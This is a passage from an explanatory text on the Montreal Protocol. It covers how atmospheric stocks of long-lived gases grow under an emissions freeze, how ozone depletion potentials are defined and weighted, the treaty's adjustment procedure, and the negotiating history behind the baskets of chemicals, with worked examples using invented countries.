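The consumption test gave large users particular power. The United States accounted for 28 per cent of world consumption, so if the Parties together had accounted for less than 84 per cent, it would have held more than a third of their total and could have blocked any attempt to cancel the cut. A CFC producer deciding in 1988 whether to invest in substitutes therefore had good reason to expect the cut, even though the treaty allowed the Parties to cancel it.

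The Parties never tested the rule. In London they replaced the paragraph that contained it and brought the 50 per cent limit forward to January 1995.

### Why the stock rises under a freeze

A freeze on emissions does not freeze the amount of a long-lived gas in the atmosphere. Let S be that amount, E the yearly emissions and τ (tau) the average time that the gas survives, in years. Natural processes remove about S/τ a year, so the stock changes at the rate

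dS/dt = E − S/τ

The stock of a gas in the atmosphere is steady only when emissions equal removal. If a gas has a lifetime of 100 years and a stock of 2 million tonnes, natural processes remove 2,000,000 ÷ 100 = 20,000 tonnes a year. With emissions of 100,000 tonnes a year, the stock grows by 80,000 tonnes a year, and holding it steady requires an immediate emissions cut of 80 per cent.

If emissions stay constant at any level E, the stock after t years is

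S(t) = Eτ + (S₀ − Eτ)e^(−t/τ)

where S₀ is the stock at the start. The table applies this formula to several cuts, each made at once.

| Cut in emissions | Stock after 50 years (million tonnes) | After 100 years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (freeze) | 5.1 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 5.8 | 8 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

Under a freeze, the stock eventually reaches five times its starting level. A 50 per cent cut slows the rise considerably, but the stock still grows to two and a half times its starting level. At first, the real stock would rise somewhat faster than the table shows, because old refrigerators and foam keep leaking after supply falls.

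The numbers for the main CFCs were similar. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations scientific body, estimated the immediate emission cuts that would hold each gas at its current concentration. The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* gives 70 to 75 per cent for CFC-11 and 75 to 85 per cent for CFC-12. Its other data are consistent with the CFC-12 range. The concentration of CFC-12 was 484 parts per trillion and was rising by 17 a year, and the gas had a lifetime of about 130 years. Removal was therefore 484 ÷ 130 = 3.7 parts per trillion a year, and emissions were adding 17 + 3.7 = 20.7. Stabilizing the concentration required cutting emissions by 17 ÷ 20.7, or 82 per cent.

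A freeze works far better on a short-lived gas. The solvent methyl chloroform lasts about 6.3 years in the atmosphere, so under constant emissions its concentration would get 95 per cent of the way to a steady level in 19 years.

Before they signed, the negotiators had evidence that a freeze would not stop chlorine from rising. In April 1987, modellers from Europe and the United States met in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare nine possible paths for emissions. UNEP reports that chlorine in the models rose from about 2.8 parts per billion to 8 even with a worldwide freeze, from 1990, on all the chlorine and bromine gases studied. Yet the modellers predicted that ozone loss under this freeze would stay below 2 per cent by 2050, partly because they assumed that carbon dioxide and methane would continue to rise, which reduces the calculated loss. A government that looked at the ozone figure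 could reasonably think that a freeze and a modest cut would be enough.

That view became much harder to defend within two years. Scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone hole mainly to chlorine and bromine, whose reactions on polar clouds the earlier models had left out. In September 1988, before the treaty had taken effect, Thomas called for a complete phase-out of CFCs (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). A year later UNEP published projections for the London negotiations, assuming that every country took part and that HCFCs replaced half of the CFCs in any phase-out.

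| Controls | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion; about 3 in 1989) |
|---|---|
| Treaty as signed in 1987 | 8 |
| CFC phase-out | 6 |
| CFC phase-out and a freeze on methyl chloroform | 4.5 |
| Phase-out of CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | 3.5 |

No CFC schedule, however strict, could stabilize chlorine on its own, because two important sources were outside the treaty. Modellers had assumed that one of them, methyl chloroform, would grow by 3 per cent a year if uncontrolled.

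UNEP's scientists estimated that each further year of CFC emissions at the 1989 rate would delay chlorine's fall below 2 parts per billion, roughly the level at which the Antarctic hole had appeared, by about five years. The invented gas above behaves the same way. A further year of emissions raises its stock by 80,000 tonnes, or 4 per cent, and the stock takes 3.9 years to fall back by that amount after emissions stop. With the extra year of emissions included, the total delay is 4.9 years.

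### Tightening the limits without ratification

Governments normally have to ratify a change to a treaty before it binds them. The Protocol provides a faster route, called an adjustment, for changing the limits or ODPs of chemicals that it already controls. As UNEP gives the 1987 text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Expert panels assess the existing limits.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed change to the Parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
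3. The Parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that they represent at least half of the Parties' consumption.
4. The decision binds every Party, including any that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the office that keeps its official text, circulates it, unless the Parties choose another date.

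Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting used both routes. UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* records that the lawyers preparing for London had to produce two separate texts, one of them for countries to ratify. The EEC's *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) noted that, of the two London decisions, "only the amendment needs to be approved".

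The adjustment, with its faster CFC and halon cuts, took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting. The amendment, which covered methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and ten more CFCs, took more than two years, taking effect on 10 August 1992. By UNEP's count, only 30 of the 82 states in the Protocol had ratified it by then, along with the Community. The other 52 were bound by the new CFC schedule but not by the limits on the added chemicals.

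The Copenhagen meeting, which ended on 25 November 1992, set a 25 per cent limit from 1 January 1994. If that change had needed ratification and had taken as long as the London amendment, it would have entered into force in January 1995, a year after the limit was due to begin.

Standard wording simplified the negotiation. UNEP's draft for Copenhagen, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, repeats the London sentence for the 1994 consumption limit with a new date and percentage. Only the words "twenty-five" are in square brackets, which mark them as still open to negotiation.

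An adjustment can loosen some steps while tightening others. The London schedule removed the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993 and kept the freeze until the end of 1994. This made it looser than the original schedule for those eighteen months, but far stricter afterwards. The Parties also promised to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding up the cuts, and the Copenhagen changes eliminated most of the looser period before it began.

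The voting rule was contentious because adjustments could bind countries that voted against them. Under the 1987 rule, the United States and the European Community together consumed enough to block any adjustment. In Nairobi, several developing countries asked that no decision affecting them pass without the consent of every Article 5 Party voting. The current text, as UNEP gives it, drops the consumption test. A two-thirds vote must now include a majority of the Article 5 Parties voting and a majority of the other Parties voting, so developing countries can block a change as a group but not individually.

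### The 150 per cent limit of 1991–92

From 1 July 1991 to 31 December 1992, Article 2A limits each Party's CFC use to 150 per cent of its 1986 level. This period lasts eighteen months instead of the usual twelve, so the permitted average stays at the freeze level of 100 per cent a year. Norland, with its baseline of 4,800 ODP tonnes, could consume 7,200 over the whole period.

The long period moved the schedule onto the calendar year. The freeze had begun in July 1989, so the first control periods ran from July to June, but governments reported their data by calendar year. UNEP records that the lawyers who prepared the July 1987 draft had noticed that this mismatch could make compliance hard to measure. By August 1992, only two Parties had sent figures for the first July-to-June period and eight for the second.

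The longer period also let a country shift some consumption between years. If Norland consumed 1,800 ODP tonnes in the second half of 1991, it could consume 5,400 in 1992, above its normal yearly limit, and still comply. From 1993 it had to meet the limit in each calendar year.

### What "zero" permits

The CFC limit for industrial countries has been zero since 1996, but factories can still lawfully make some CFCs because those used as feedstock do not count as production. Users may also draw on recycled CFCs and stocks left from earlier years. A separate allowance, with its own declining limits, covered production for developing countries until 2010.

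The Parties can also permit production or consumption for uses they agree are essential. Suppose Norland needs 40 ODP tonnes for medical aerosols and the Parties approve that amount. Its limit for the year becomes 40 ODP tonnes instead of zero, but it may not use the allowance for refrigerators. This exemption requires the Parties to judge the use itself, while ordinary limits let each country choose its own uses.

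The essential-use exemption began with halons. In Nairobi, one delegation said halons were important in nuclear power plants and submarines, and feared a complete phase-out before anyone had found effective substitutes. Another opposed any exemption because it might discourage research into substitutes. According to UNEP's text, the London adjustment allowed exemptions from the halon cuts where no adequate alternatives existed, and required the Parties to identify any essential uses by January 1993.

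The schedule agreed in London would have reduced the CFC limit to zero in 2000, with no such exemption. The rule now in force sets the date at 1996 and includes the exemption. The exemption probably made the earlier date easier to accept, since governments could end most uses without first finding a substitute for every medical product.

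## How is each chemical's harm to ozone turned into a number?

The schedules limit ODP tonnes, so every baseline and every cut depends on the weights of the chemicals in it. The scientific definition of ODP appears in OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants*, a fact sheet from the UNEP branch that helps developing countries comply. Imagine releasing one kilogram of a chemical and adding up the change in the world's total ozone for as long as the chemical has any effect. Then do the same for a kilogram of CFC-11. The ODP is the ratio of the two:

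ODP of X = total ozone loss from 1 kg of X ÷ total ozone loss from 1 kg of CFC-11

A chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the ozone loss caused by emitting one kilogram of it, divided by the loss caused by one kilogram of CFC-11, so CFC-11 has an ODP of exactly 1. Nobody can observe the effect of a single kilogram, so scientists calculate it with models of the atmosphere. They often run a model with constant emissions until ozone settles at a new level, which is why ODP is called a steady-state index. This gives the same result as tracking a single kilogram as it decays, as long as ozone loss is proportional to the amount of gas. If emissions are constant at one kilogram a year, the amount in the atmosphere settles at τ kilograms, where τ is the gas's lifetime in years. If a single kilogram is emitted and decays, the amounts left each year add up to about τ kilogram-years.

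Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, introduced the ozone depletion potential (ODP) in 1981. His report, *Relative efficiency of a number of halocarbons for destroying stratospheric ozone*, compared chemicals in a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air that varies only with height. Chemists had calculated similar "efficiency factors" since the mid-1970s. By the end of the 1980s, several groups were calculating ODPs with different models. *Relative Effects on Stratospheric Ozone of Halogenated Methanes and Ethanes*, by Fisher, Hales and colleagues, brought together modellers from Livermore, the University of Oslo, a research company and DuPont, which made CFCs.

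A ratio avoids some of the errors in an absolute prediction. If a model exaggerates the ozone loss from all chlorine by a fifth, it exaggerates the loss from both chemicals by the same proportion, and the error cancels. Governments negotiating a treaty can therefore agree on how chemicals compare while scientists still disagree about how much ozone the world will lose.

### What makes an ODP high or low

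A chemical does more damage if it lasts longer, because more of it reaches the stratosphere. CFCs, which contain no hydrogen, survive for decades, but HCFCs contain hydrogen, so natural radicals in the lower atmosphere break most of them down before they reach the stratosphere. The damage also depends on how many chlorine and bromine atoms each molecule contains and what share of them it releases in the stratosphere.

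Scientists can combine these properties in a formula that relies partly on measurements, known as the semi-empirical method:

ODP = (f ÷ f₁₁) × (τ ÷ τ₁₁) × (M₁₁ ÷ M) × (n_Cl + α × n_Br) ÷ 3

Here f is the share of the chemical's chlorine and bromine released in a chosen part of the stratosphere, τ is the chemical's lifetime and M is the mass of its molecule. The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11. The mass term converts kilograms into numbers of molecules. The last term is the number of chlorine atoms plus α (alpha) times the number of bromine atoms, all divided by three, the number of chlorine atoms in CFC-11, where α is bromine's destructiveness relative to chlorine.

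For HCFC-22, with one chlorine atom and a lifetime of about 12 years, the formula gives

(0.13 ÷ 0.47) × (12 ÷ 52) × (137.4 ÷ 86.5) × (1 ÷ 3) = 0.034

The table repeats the calculation for other chemicals, with α set at 60.

| Chemical | Chlorine or bromine atoms | Lifetime (years) | Share released | Molecular mass | ODP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 3 chlorine | 52 | 0.47 | 137.4 | 1 |
| CFC-12 | 2 chlorine | 102 | 0.23 | 120.9 | 0.73 |
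| HCFC-22 | 1 chlorine | 12 | 0.13 | 86.5 | 0.034 |
| Halon-1301 | 1 bromine | 72 | 0.28 | 148.9 | 15.2 |

All of these match the values OzonAction gives from the 2014 scientific assessment. CFC-12 lasts about twice as long as CFC-11 but releases its chlorine half as readily, so these differences nearly cancel. Its ODP is below 1 mainly because it has two chlorine atoms instead of three. Halon-1301 has a high ODP almost entirely because of its bromine. If its bromine atom were only as destructive as a chlorine atom, its ODP would be about 0.25.

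A simpler index, the chlorine loading potential, omits the release term. *Ozone Depletion and CLPs*, a chapter of the 1991 assessment, defines this potential as the chlorine that a gas delivers to the stratosphere, relative to CFC-11. HCFC-22 has a value of about 0.12, more than three times its ODP, because much of the chlorine it carries into the stratosphere stays bound in the molecule.

### The table of April 1987

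At the Geneva session in April 1987, a scientific sub-group recommended an ODP for each chemical and listed it beside the chemical's estimated world production in 1985. The last two columns below come from multiplying these figures.

| Chemical | Recommended ODP | 1985 production (thousand tonnes) | Weighted (thousand ODP tonnes) | Share of weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 340 | 340 | 30.8% |
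| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 440 | 440 | 39.9% |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 160 | 128 | 11.6% |
| CFC-114 | 1.0 | very low | – | – |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 | very low | – | – |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | about 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Halon-1211 | 3 | about 10 | 30 | 2.7% |
| HCFC-22 | 0.05 | 210 | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| Methyl chloroform | 0.1 | 550 | 55 | 5.0% |
| Total | | 1,720 | 1,103.5 | 100% |

CFC-11 and CFC-12 together make up 780 of the 1,103.5 thousand ODP tonnes, or 71 per cent. UNEP reports that the scientists rounded this to 70 per cent of predicted ozone depletion and attributed another 12 per cent to CFC-113. Methyl chloroform was the largest item by mass, at 32 per cent of production, while the halons made up barely 1 per cent. But after weighting, the halons do more than twice as much harm as methyl chloroform.

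These shares measure the harm that one year's production would eventually do if all of it escaped, not how much each chemical had already contributed to ozone loss. Some of the HCFC-22 and CFC-113 went into making other chemicals and never reached the air, and much of the halon would sit in fire extinguishers for years. Carbon tetrachloride, which the Parties later gave a weight of 1.1, is not included.

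The scientists used the table to argue against controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two chemicals covered by the European Community's proposals. A user who replaced 100 tonnes of CFC-12 with 100 tonnes of CFC-114 would do as much harm, and switching to CFC-115 would reduce the harm by only 40 per cent. Production of the less common chemicals was also growing fast. The sub-group therefore recommended considering all the long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals (those with no hydrogen) together in the protocol.

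HCFC-22 looked far more promising as a substitute, but one widely used refrigerant combined it with CFC-115. The two make up roughly equal parts of the mixture, so its ODP is about

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.325

which the scientists gave as 0.3. The list also included three possible substitutes that nobody yet made commercially. Two had ODPs below 0.05. The third, now called HFC-134a, had an ODP of zero.

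### Why the halon values were provisional

The sub-group was less sure of its figures for CFC-114, CFC-115 and the halons, and asked UNEP to arrange better calculations quickly. The halons were especially difficult because bromine destroys ozone partly through reactions involving chlorine, so a bromine atom does more damage where there is more chlorine. Bromine and chlorine each form a compound with oxygen, and when these two compounds react, they free both atoms to attack ozone again.

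The recommended values assumed the 1987 chlorine level, which the scientists estimated at about 2.5 parts per billion. More chlorine would raise the ODPs of both halons. A halon's ODP therefore depends partly on the atmosphere it enters, and it changes with how well the treaty controls CFCs.

*Bromine-chlorine coupling in the Antarctic Ozone Hole* gives an idea of the variation. The study modelled a single parcel of air over Antarctica from August to November, with different amounts of chlorine and bromine. A bromine atom destroyed between 33 and 55 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. Using these figures as α in the formula above would give halon-1301 an ODP of 8.4 or 14. Conditions over Antarctica are too unusual for either to serve as a worldwide value.

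The study also found that when bromine levels fell, chlorine destroyed more ozone in its place. Adding up ODP tonnes leaves out this interaction because it counts cuts in halons and CFCs as separate gains, even though the benefit of each depends somewhat on the other.

Halon-2402 had no value when governments signed the treaty. Its entry read "to be determined", so a country that used it could not work out its halon total. In October 1988 a scientific meeting recommended a value of 6.0. According to UNEP, lawyers thought that the Parties could set the value either by a formal amendment or by agreeing on it at their first meeting. One delegation reserved its position and suggested considering new figures for CFC-114 and CFC-115 at the same time.

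### The treaty's weights and later estimates

In the annexes to *The Montreal Protocol*, halon-2402 now has a value of 6.0, while CFC-114, CFC-115 and all the other CFCs and halons that the sub-group listed still have their April 1987 values. A note beneath the original list describes the values as estimates that the Parties will review and revise periodically.

For many of the less common HCFCs, the annexes give a range instead of a single number, because the same atoms can be arranged into several different molecules. A Party must use the top of the range. HCFC-235, for example, has a range of 0.03 to 0.52 and counts at 0.52. The main commercial HCFCs have their own values, so HCFC-123 counts at 0.02 although the range for its family goes up to 0.06. The rule gives a firm that wants to sell an untested arrangement a reason to have it measured.

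Meanwhile, the scientific estimates have kept changing. Every few years, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP publish an assessment of the ozone layer with new ODPs. OzonAction compares several of these with the legal weights.

| Chemical | Legal weight | 1998 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
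| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.034 |
| HCFC-141b | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.102 |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 15.9 | 15.2 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |

Judged by the 2014 figures, the treaty's values for harm to ozone are about 60 per cent too high for HCFC-22, about 50 per cent too high for carbon tetrachloride and a third too low for halon-1301. But these errors would not have changed the main conclusion of 1987. If the 2014 values replace the old ones for CFC-12, CFC-113, HCFC-22 and halon-1301, CFC-11 and CFC-12 still account for 64 per cent of the weighted total, and halon-1301's share rises from 9 to 15 per cent.

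WMO and UNEP published further assessments in 2018 and 2022, and the next is nearly complete. The US agency NOAA, which has a scientist among the assessment's co-chairs, offers a 55-page executive summary on its page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The full report is not yet out, and NOAA lists 31 December 2026 as its submission date.

### Why the Parties leave the weights alone

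The Parties can change a chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP) by adjustment under Article 2, paragraph 9. In 1995, they lowered methyl bromide's ODP from 0.7 to 0.6 in their *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

Oddly, that change made no difference to how much methyl bromide a country could use. Methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group, so a new weight changes the baseline and current use by the same proportion. Take a country that consumed 1,000 tonnes in 1991, under a limit of 75 per cent:

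- At the old weight, the baseline is 700 ODP tonnes and the limit is 525, which allows 525 ÷ 0.7 = 750 tonnes.
- At the new weight, the baseline is 600 ODP tonnes and the limit is 450, which allows 450 ÷ 0.6 = 750 tonnes.

The Parties changed how much users could have by changing the limits themselves. The same 1995 decision cut the share of CFC consumption counted in the industrial countries' HCFC baseline from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent.

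A new weight does matter when one limit covers several chemicals. Suppose that a country's halon baseline consists of 1,000 tonnes of halon-1211 and 500 tonnes of halon-1301:

1,000 × 3 + 500 × 10 = 8,000 ODP tonnes

If a country has a baseline of 8,000 ODP tonnes, with 3,000 from halon-1211 and 5,000 from halon-1301, a limit of 50 per cent allows it to consume 4,000. It has given up halon-1211 and uses 400 tonnes of halon-1301, which puts it exactly at the limit. If the Parties now raise halon-1301's weight from 10 to 15, the country's baseline becomes 10,500 and its limit 5,250, but its consumption becomes 6,000. It is then in breach by 750 ODP tonnes without having used any more halon. A country that had kept halon-1211 and given up halon-1301 would be allowed to consume more, because its limit would rise while its measured consumption stayed the same.

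Parties therefore have good reason to avoid changing weights midway through a schedule, when firms have already invested based on the old ones. A change would also affect the agreements that fund HCFC phase-outs in developing countries because, as OzonAction notes, these state the permitted totals in ODP tonnes. A limit of 55 ODP tonnes allows 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 at the legal weight, but it would allow about 1,600 at the 2014 estimate unless someone rewrote the agreement.

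Frequent updates would not always have made the weights more accurate. The estimate for methyl bromide was 0.37 in 1998, well below the value that the Parties had just adopted, but by 2010 it had risen to 0.66. Following the latest estimate each time would have meant a large cut in the weight and then a larger increase. When modellers suggested new ODPs for all the controlled chemicals in the late 1980s, UNEP replied that the original values were within the range of the new calculations and could still be used.

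Once a chemical's limit reaches zero, its weight hardly matters, because any weight multiplied by zero tonnes is zero. The limits for CFCs and halons are now zero, apart from exempted uses, so correcting their weights would achieve very little.

### Harm in the first decades

An ODP adds up harm over all time, so it gives little information about when the harm occurs. HCFC-22 does most of its damage within twenty years, while CFC-11 does its damage over more than a century. According to the 1991 assessment, HCFCs and many halons could have two to five times the near-term impact that their steady-state ODPs suggest (*Ozone Depletion and CLPs*).

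A rough calculation gives a similar result. If a gas has a lifetime of τ years, the share of its total effect that falls within the first T years is 1 − e^(−T/τ). The table shows this share for HCFC-22 and CFC-11, ignoring the few years the gases take to reach the stratosphere.

| Period after release | Share of HCFC-22's effect | Share of CFC-11's effect | HCFC-22's harm relative to CFC-11's |
|---|---|---|---|
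| 10 years | 57% | 17% | 0.11 |
| 20 years | 81% | 32% | 0.086 |
| 50 years | 98% | 62% | 0.054 |
| All time | 100% | 100% | 0.034 |

This matters because HCFCs were replacing CFCs just as stratospheric chlorine was approaching its peak, when a quick pulse of extra chlorine was least desirable. Even by the ten-year figure, though, HCFC-22 is only about one-ninth as harmful as CFC-11, so the switch was still worth making. A weight based on ten years would also have ignored most of the damage from CFCs. The Parties kept the steady-state weights and gave HCFCs their own phase-out, which seems better than choosing another time horizon.

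A worldwide average also doesn't show where ozone is lost. A later Livermore study, *Aspects of CFC relative ozone destruction efficiencies*, used a two-dimensional model, which distinguishes latitudes as well as heights. In some cases the relative efficiencies were larger near the poles than near the equator, and the older one-dimensional model overestimated the global average. The study advised taking this into account when using such numbers to decide on CFC production. But a treaty could hardly weight each chemical differently by latitude, because the gases mix throughout the lower atmosphere wherever they are released.

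### Warming and nitrous oxide

ODP does not measure warming, so in April 1987 the scientists asked UNEP to measure each chemical's greenhouse effect as well. They thought that CFC-115 had a stronger effect than CFC-11 or CFC-12, and that HCFC-22 had a limited one. The warming potentials now listed in the treaty's annexes partly contradict this.

| Chemical | Legal ODP | Warming over 100 years, per kilogram (carbon dioxide = 1) |
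|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 4,750 |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 | 7,370 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HCFC-123 | 0.02 | 77 |
| HFC-134a | none | 1,430 |

HCFC-22 has about a twentieth of CFC-11's effect on ozone but more than a third of its effect on the climate. HFC-134a does not deplete ozone but is a strong greenhouse gas. No single number could rank these chemicals correctly by both effects, and the Parties eventually set separate limits for HFCs, weighted by warming.

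A chemical's ODP also doesn't determine whether a treaty should control it. In the 1987 table, methyl chloroform contributes 55 thousand ODP tonnes and halon-1211 contributes 30 thousand, yet the treaty signed that September controlled halon-1211 but not methyl chloroform.

Nitrous oxide is the main case today. It comes largely from fertilized soil, and in the stratosphere it forms nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone. Its ODP is only about 0.017, but human activity releases roughly 10 million tonnes a year:

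10,000,000 × 0.017 = 170,000 ODP tonnes

That is about 15 per cent of the weighted total for 1985, from a gas that the Protocol does not limit.

In July 2026 Lesotho asked the Parties to request a scientific and technical assessment of nitrous oxide, which it called the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting substance. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, Bahrain and several other countries objected that existing commitments already took up their time and resources, that farming in many developing countries depended on nitrous oxide, and that other treaties were better suited to address it. Russia wrongly denied that the gas had any connection with atmospheric ozone. Switzerland pointed out that nitrous oxide also has industrial uses, which could fall within the Protocol's scope, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Africa welcomed future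 discussion. Lesotho withdrew the proposal so that it could consult other African countries, and said it hoped to return to it. The Ozone Secretariat's account of the main outcomes of the Parties' meeting that November does not mention the gas.

Bahrain's point about farming has some merit, because nobody manufactures the nitrous oxide that escapes from a field, so it would never appear in a country's production or consumption figures. The Swiss suggestion fits the existing rules better, since a government can measure what a chemical plant makes, but it would not cover most emissions.

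## What could a country choose within a basket of chemicals?

The treaty limits the weighted total for a group of chemicals, usually called a basket, so a country may choose which chemicals in the group to cut. Under Article 3 of the 1987 text, as UNEP publishes it, a Party adds up its ODP tonnes separately "for each such Group". A country can therefore use more of one CFC if it uses correspondingly less of another, but it cannot use more CFCs by giving up halons.

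The five original CFCs form one basket and the three halons another. The HCFCs and the HFCs, added later, also have their own limits. Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and methyl bromide each have a group to themselves. A country can choose which uses of these three chemicals to cut, but it can't cut a different chemical instead.

### Three ways to cut 20 per cent

Westvale, another invented country, uses 30,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 40,000 of CFC-12 and 25,000 of CFC-113 a year. In thousands of ODP tonnes, its calculated level is

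30 × 1 + 40 × 1 + 25 × 0.8 = 90

A 20 per cent cut lowers its limit to 72, so it must give up 18. The table shows three ways to do this and what would happen if each chemical had a separate limit. It assumes that aerosol cans contain equal amounts of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

| Where the cut falls | CFC-11 (thousand tonnes) | CFC-12 | CFC-113 | Calculated level (thousand ODP tonnes) | Reduction using 2014 ODPs |
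|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 30 | 40 | 25 | 90 | – |
| Aerosols | 21 | 31 | 25 | 72 | 15.6 |
| Refrigeration | 30 | 22 | 25 | 72 | 13.1 |
| Electronics solvents | 30 | 40 | 2.5 | 72 | 18.2 |
| Each chemical by 20% | 24 | 32 | 20 | 72 | 15.9 |

If Westvale cuts only solvents, its electronics firms lose 22,500 tonnes of CFC-113, or 90 per cent of their supply, because each tonne counts as only 0.8 tonnes towards the required cut. If it cuts only aerosols, those firms lose none of it.

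Separate limits would still let Westvale decide which users of CFC-12 gave it up, but it would have to cut CFC-113 by 5,000 tonnes, however expensive that was. Suppose that replacing a kilogram costs $6 for CFC-113 solvents in electronics and $1 in aerosols. With a basket, Westvale could make the same weighted cut by removing another 4,000 tonnes from aerosols, which would cost $4 million instead of $30 million.

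Suppose that Westvale also uses 1,000 tonnes of halon-1301, which count as 10,000 ODP tonnes. If halons and CFCs shared a basket, Westvale could meet half of a 20 per cent cut in the combined total by giving up the halon. Because the groups are separate, it still has to cut its CFCs by 18,000 ODP tonnes. It also cannot offset extra halon use by cutting CFCs further.

### How halons came to have their own group

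At the April 1987 session in Geneva, the United States called for a freeze on all fully halogenated chemicals, including halons, "weighted collectively" by their capacity to deplete ozone. Scheduled cuts in the same chemicals would follow. The European Community cautioned that its proposals applied only to CFC-11 and CFC-12. According to UNEP, Tolba reported general agreement on freezing those two and CFC-113. He also announced a decision to consider substances "in combination" in any control measure, which he called a major advance.

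One delegate argued that UNEP's governing council had authorized talks only on CFCs, not halons, and Tolba agreed to ask it for a wider mandate. In the July draft as UNEP published it, Article 3 adds all the controlled substances into one total without dividing them into groups, but Article 2 contains a separate freeze on halons in square brackets. The lawyers who prepared the draft noted that governments still had to decide whether and how to include halons. One suggested alternative was a resolution postponing any halon freeze until after the first scientific review, because more data were needed on halons' use, emission rates and ODPs.

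The signed treaty put the halons in a second group. It froze them from 1992 and scheduled no cuts.

American documents give a military reason for treating halons separately from CFCs. Shortly before the April session, the US Department of State's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987) told the delegation to seek cuts in both. It allowed a different regime for halons after the freeze if this would bring in more countries or achieve other American aims. On 3 May, three days after the session ended, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, drafted *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* for the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee. It recommends treating halons separately and only freezing them, "because of defense uses". In an account published by ADST, Reinstein recalls that the Soviet Union was very concerned about halons for fire extinguishers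 in military aircraft, and that the United States shared its interest in protecting military uses.

The shortage of data probably mattered too. Experts had disagreed about halons at a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), the consultant Michael Gibbs thought halons had a relatively small effect because factories made little of them, equipment held them for long periods and users recovered some. John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency stressed their importance. But missing data alone would not explain why the Americans moved so quickly from asking for halon cuts to recommending only a freeze.

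Armed forces could have kept their halons even in a single basket if CFC users had given up more. In the 1985 production figures that the scientists used in Geneva, CFCs account for 908,000 ODP tonnes and halons for 130,000. Halving the combined total would have left 519,000. If halons had stayed at 130,000, CFCs would have had to fall to 389,000, a cut of 57 per cent. With separate groups, a 50 per cent cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons leave 584,000 ODP tonnes, a combined cut of only 44 per cent. Separating the groups therefore spared CFC users a steeper cut and meant that armed forces did not have to compete with them, but it allowed more damage to the ozone layer.

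### Did weighting win over Japan?

Accounts of the negotiations often claim that the weighted basket persuaded Japan to accept limits on CFC-113, which its electronics industry used to clean circuit boards. The figures make this plausible. McDonald gives Japan's 1986 shipments of the five CFCs as 132,925 tonnes, including 63,578 tonnes of CFC-113. After weighting, the total is about 120,000 ODP tonnes, including 51,000 from CFC-113.

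With a separate 20 per cent cut in each chemical, Japan would have had to give up about 12,700 tonnes of CFC-113. With all five chemicals in one basket, it could have kept all its CFC-113 by cutting the other four by 35 per cent. Ending CFC use in aerosols would have provided about half of that reduction, if McDonald is right that "blowing" in the Japanese figures means aerosols.

The basket would have helped Japan much less with a 50 per cent cut. To keep all its CFC-113, Japan would have had to cut the other CFCs by 87 per cent, leaving very little for refrigeration and foam. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) names Japan among the opponents of the second cut, and the Domestic Policy Council recorded that Japan and the Community wanted this extra 30 per cent to depend on a majority vote.

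The timing only partly fits the claim. The guidance of 3 May describes Japan as the latest to accept CFC-113, just after delegates had agreed to treat the chemicals in combination. But on 22 April, before that agreement, the US Department of State had already noted that Japan seemed to be moving beyond CFC-11 and CFC-12. In its Geneva statement, Japan mentioned neither CFC-113 nor weighting, but asked for a realistic treaty and shared information about substitutes and recycling.

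The documents give another reason for Japan's change of position. Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, reported that Japan and West Germany had told the Americans they were rethinking their positions because of high-level approaches from Washington. This may have been partly flattery, and Benedick was using it to argue against weakening the American position. Still, it is direct evidence of diplomatic pressure, while the evidence that the basket won Japan over is circumstantial. The basket probably made limits on CFC-113 easier for Japan to accept, but these documents don't show that it was decisive.

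### Aerosols first

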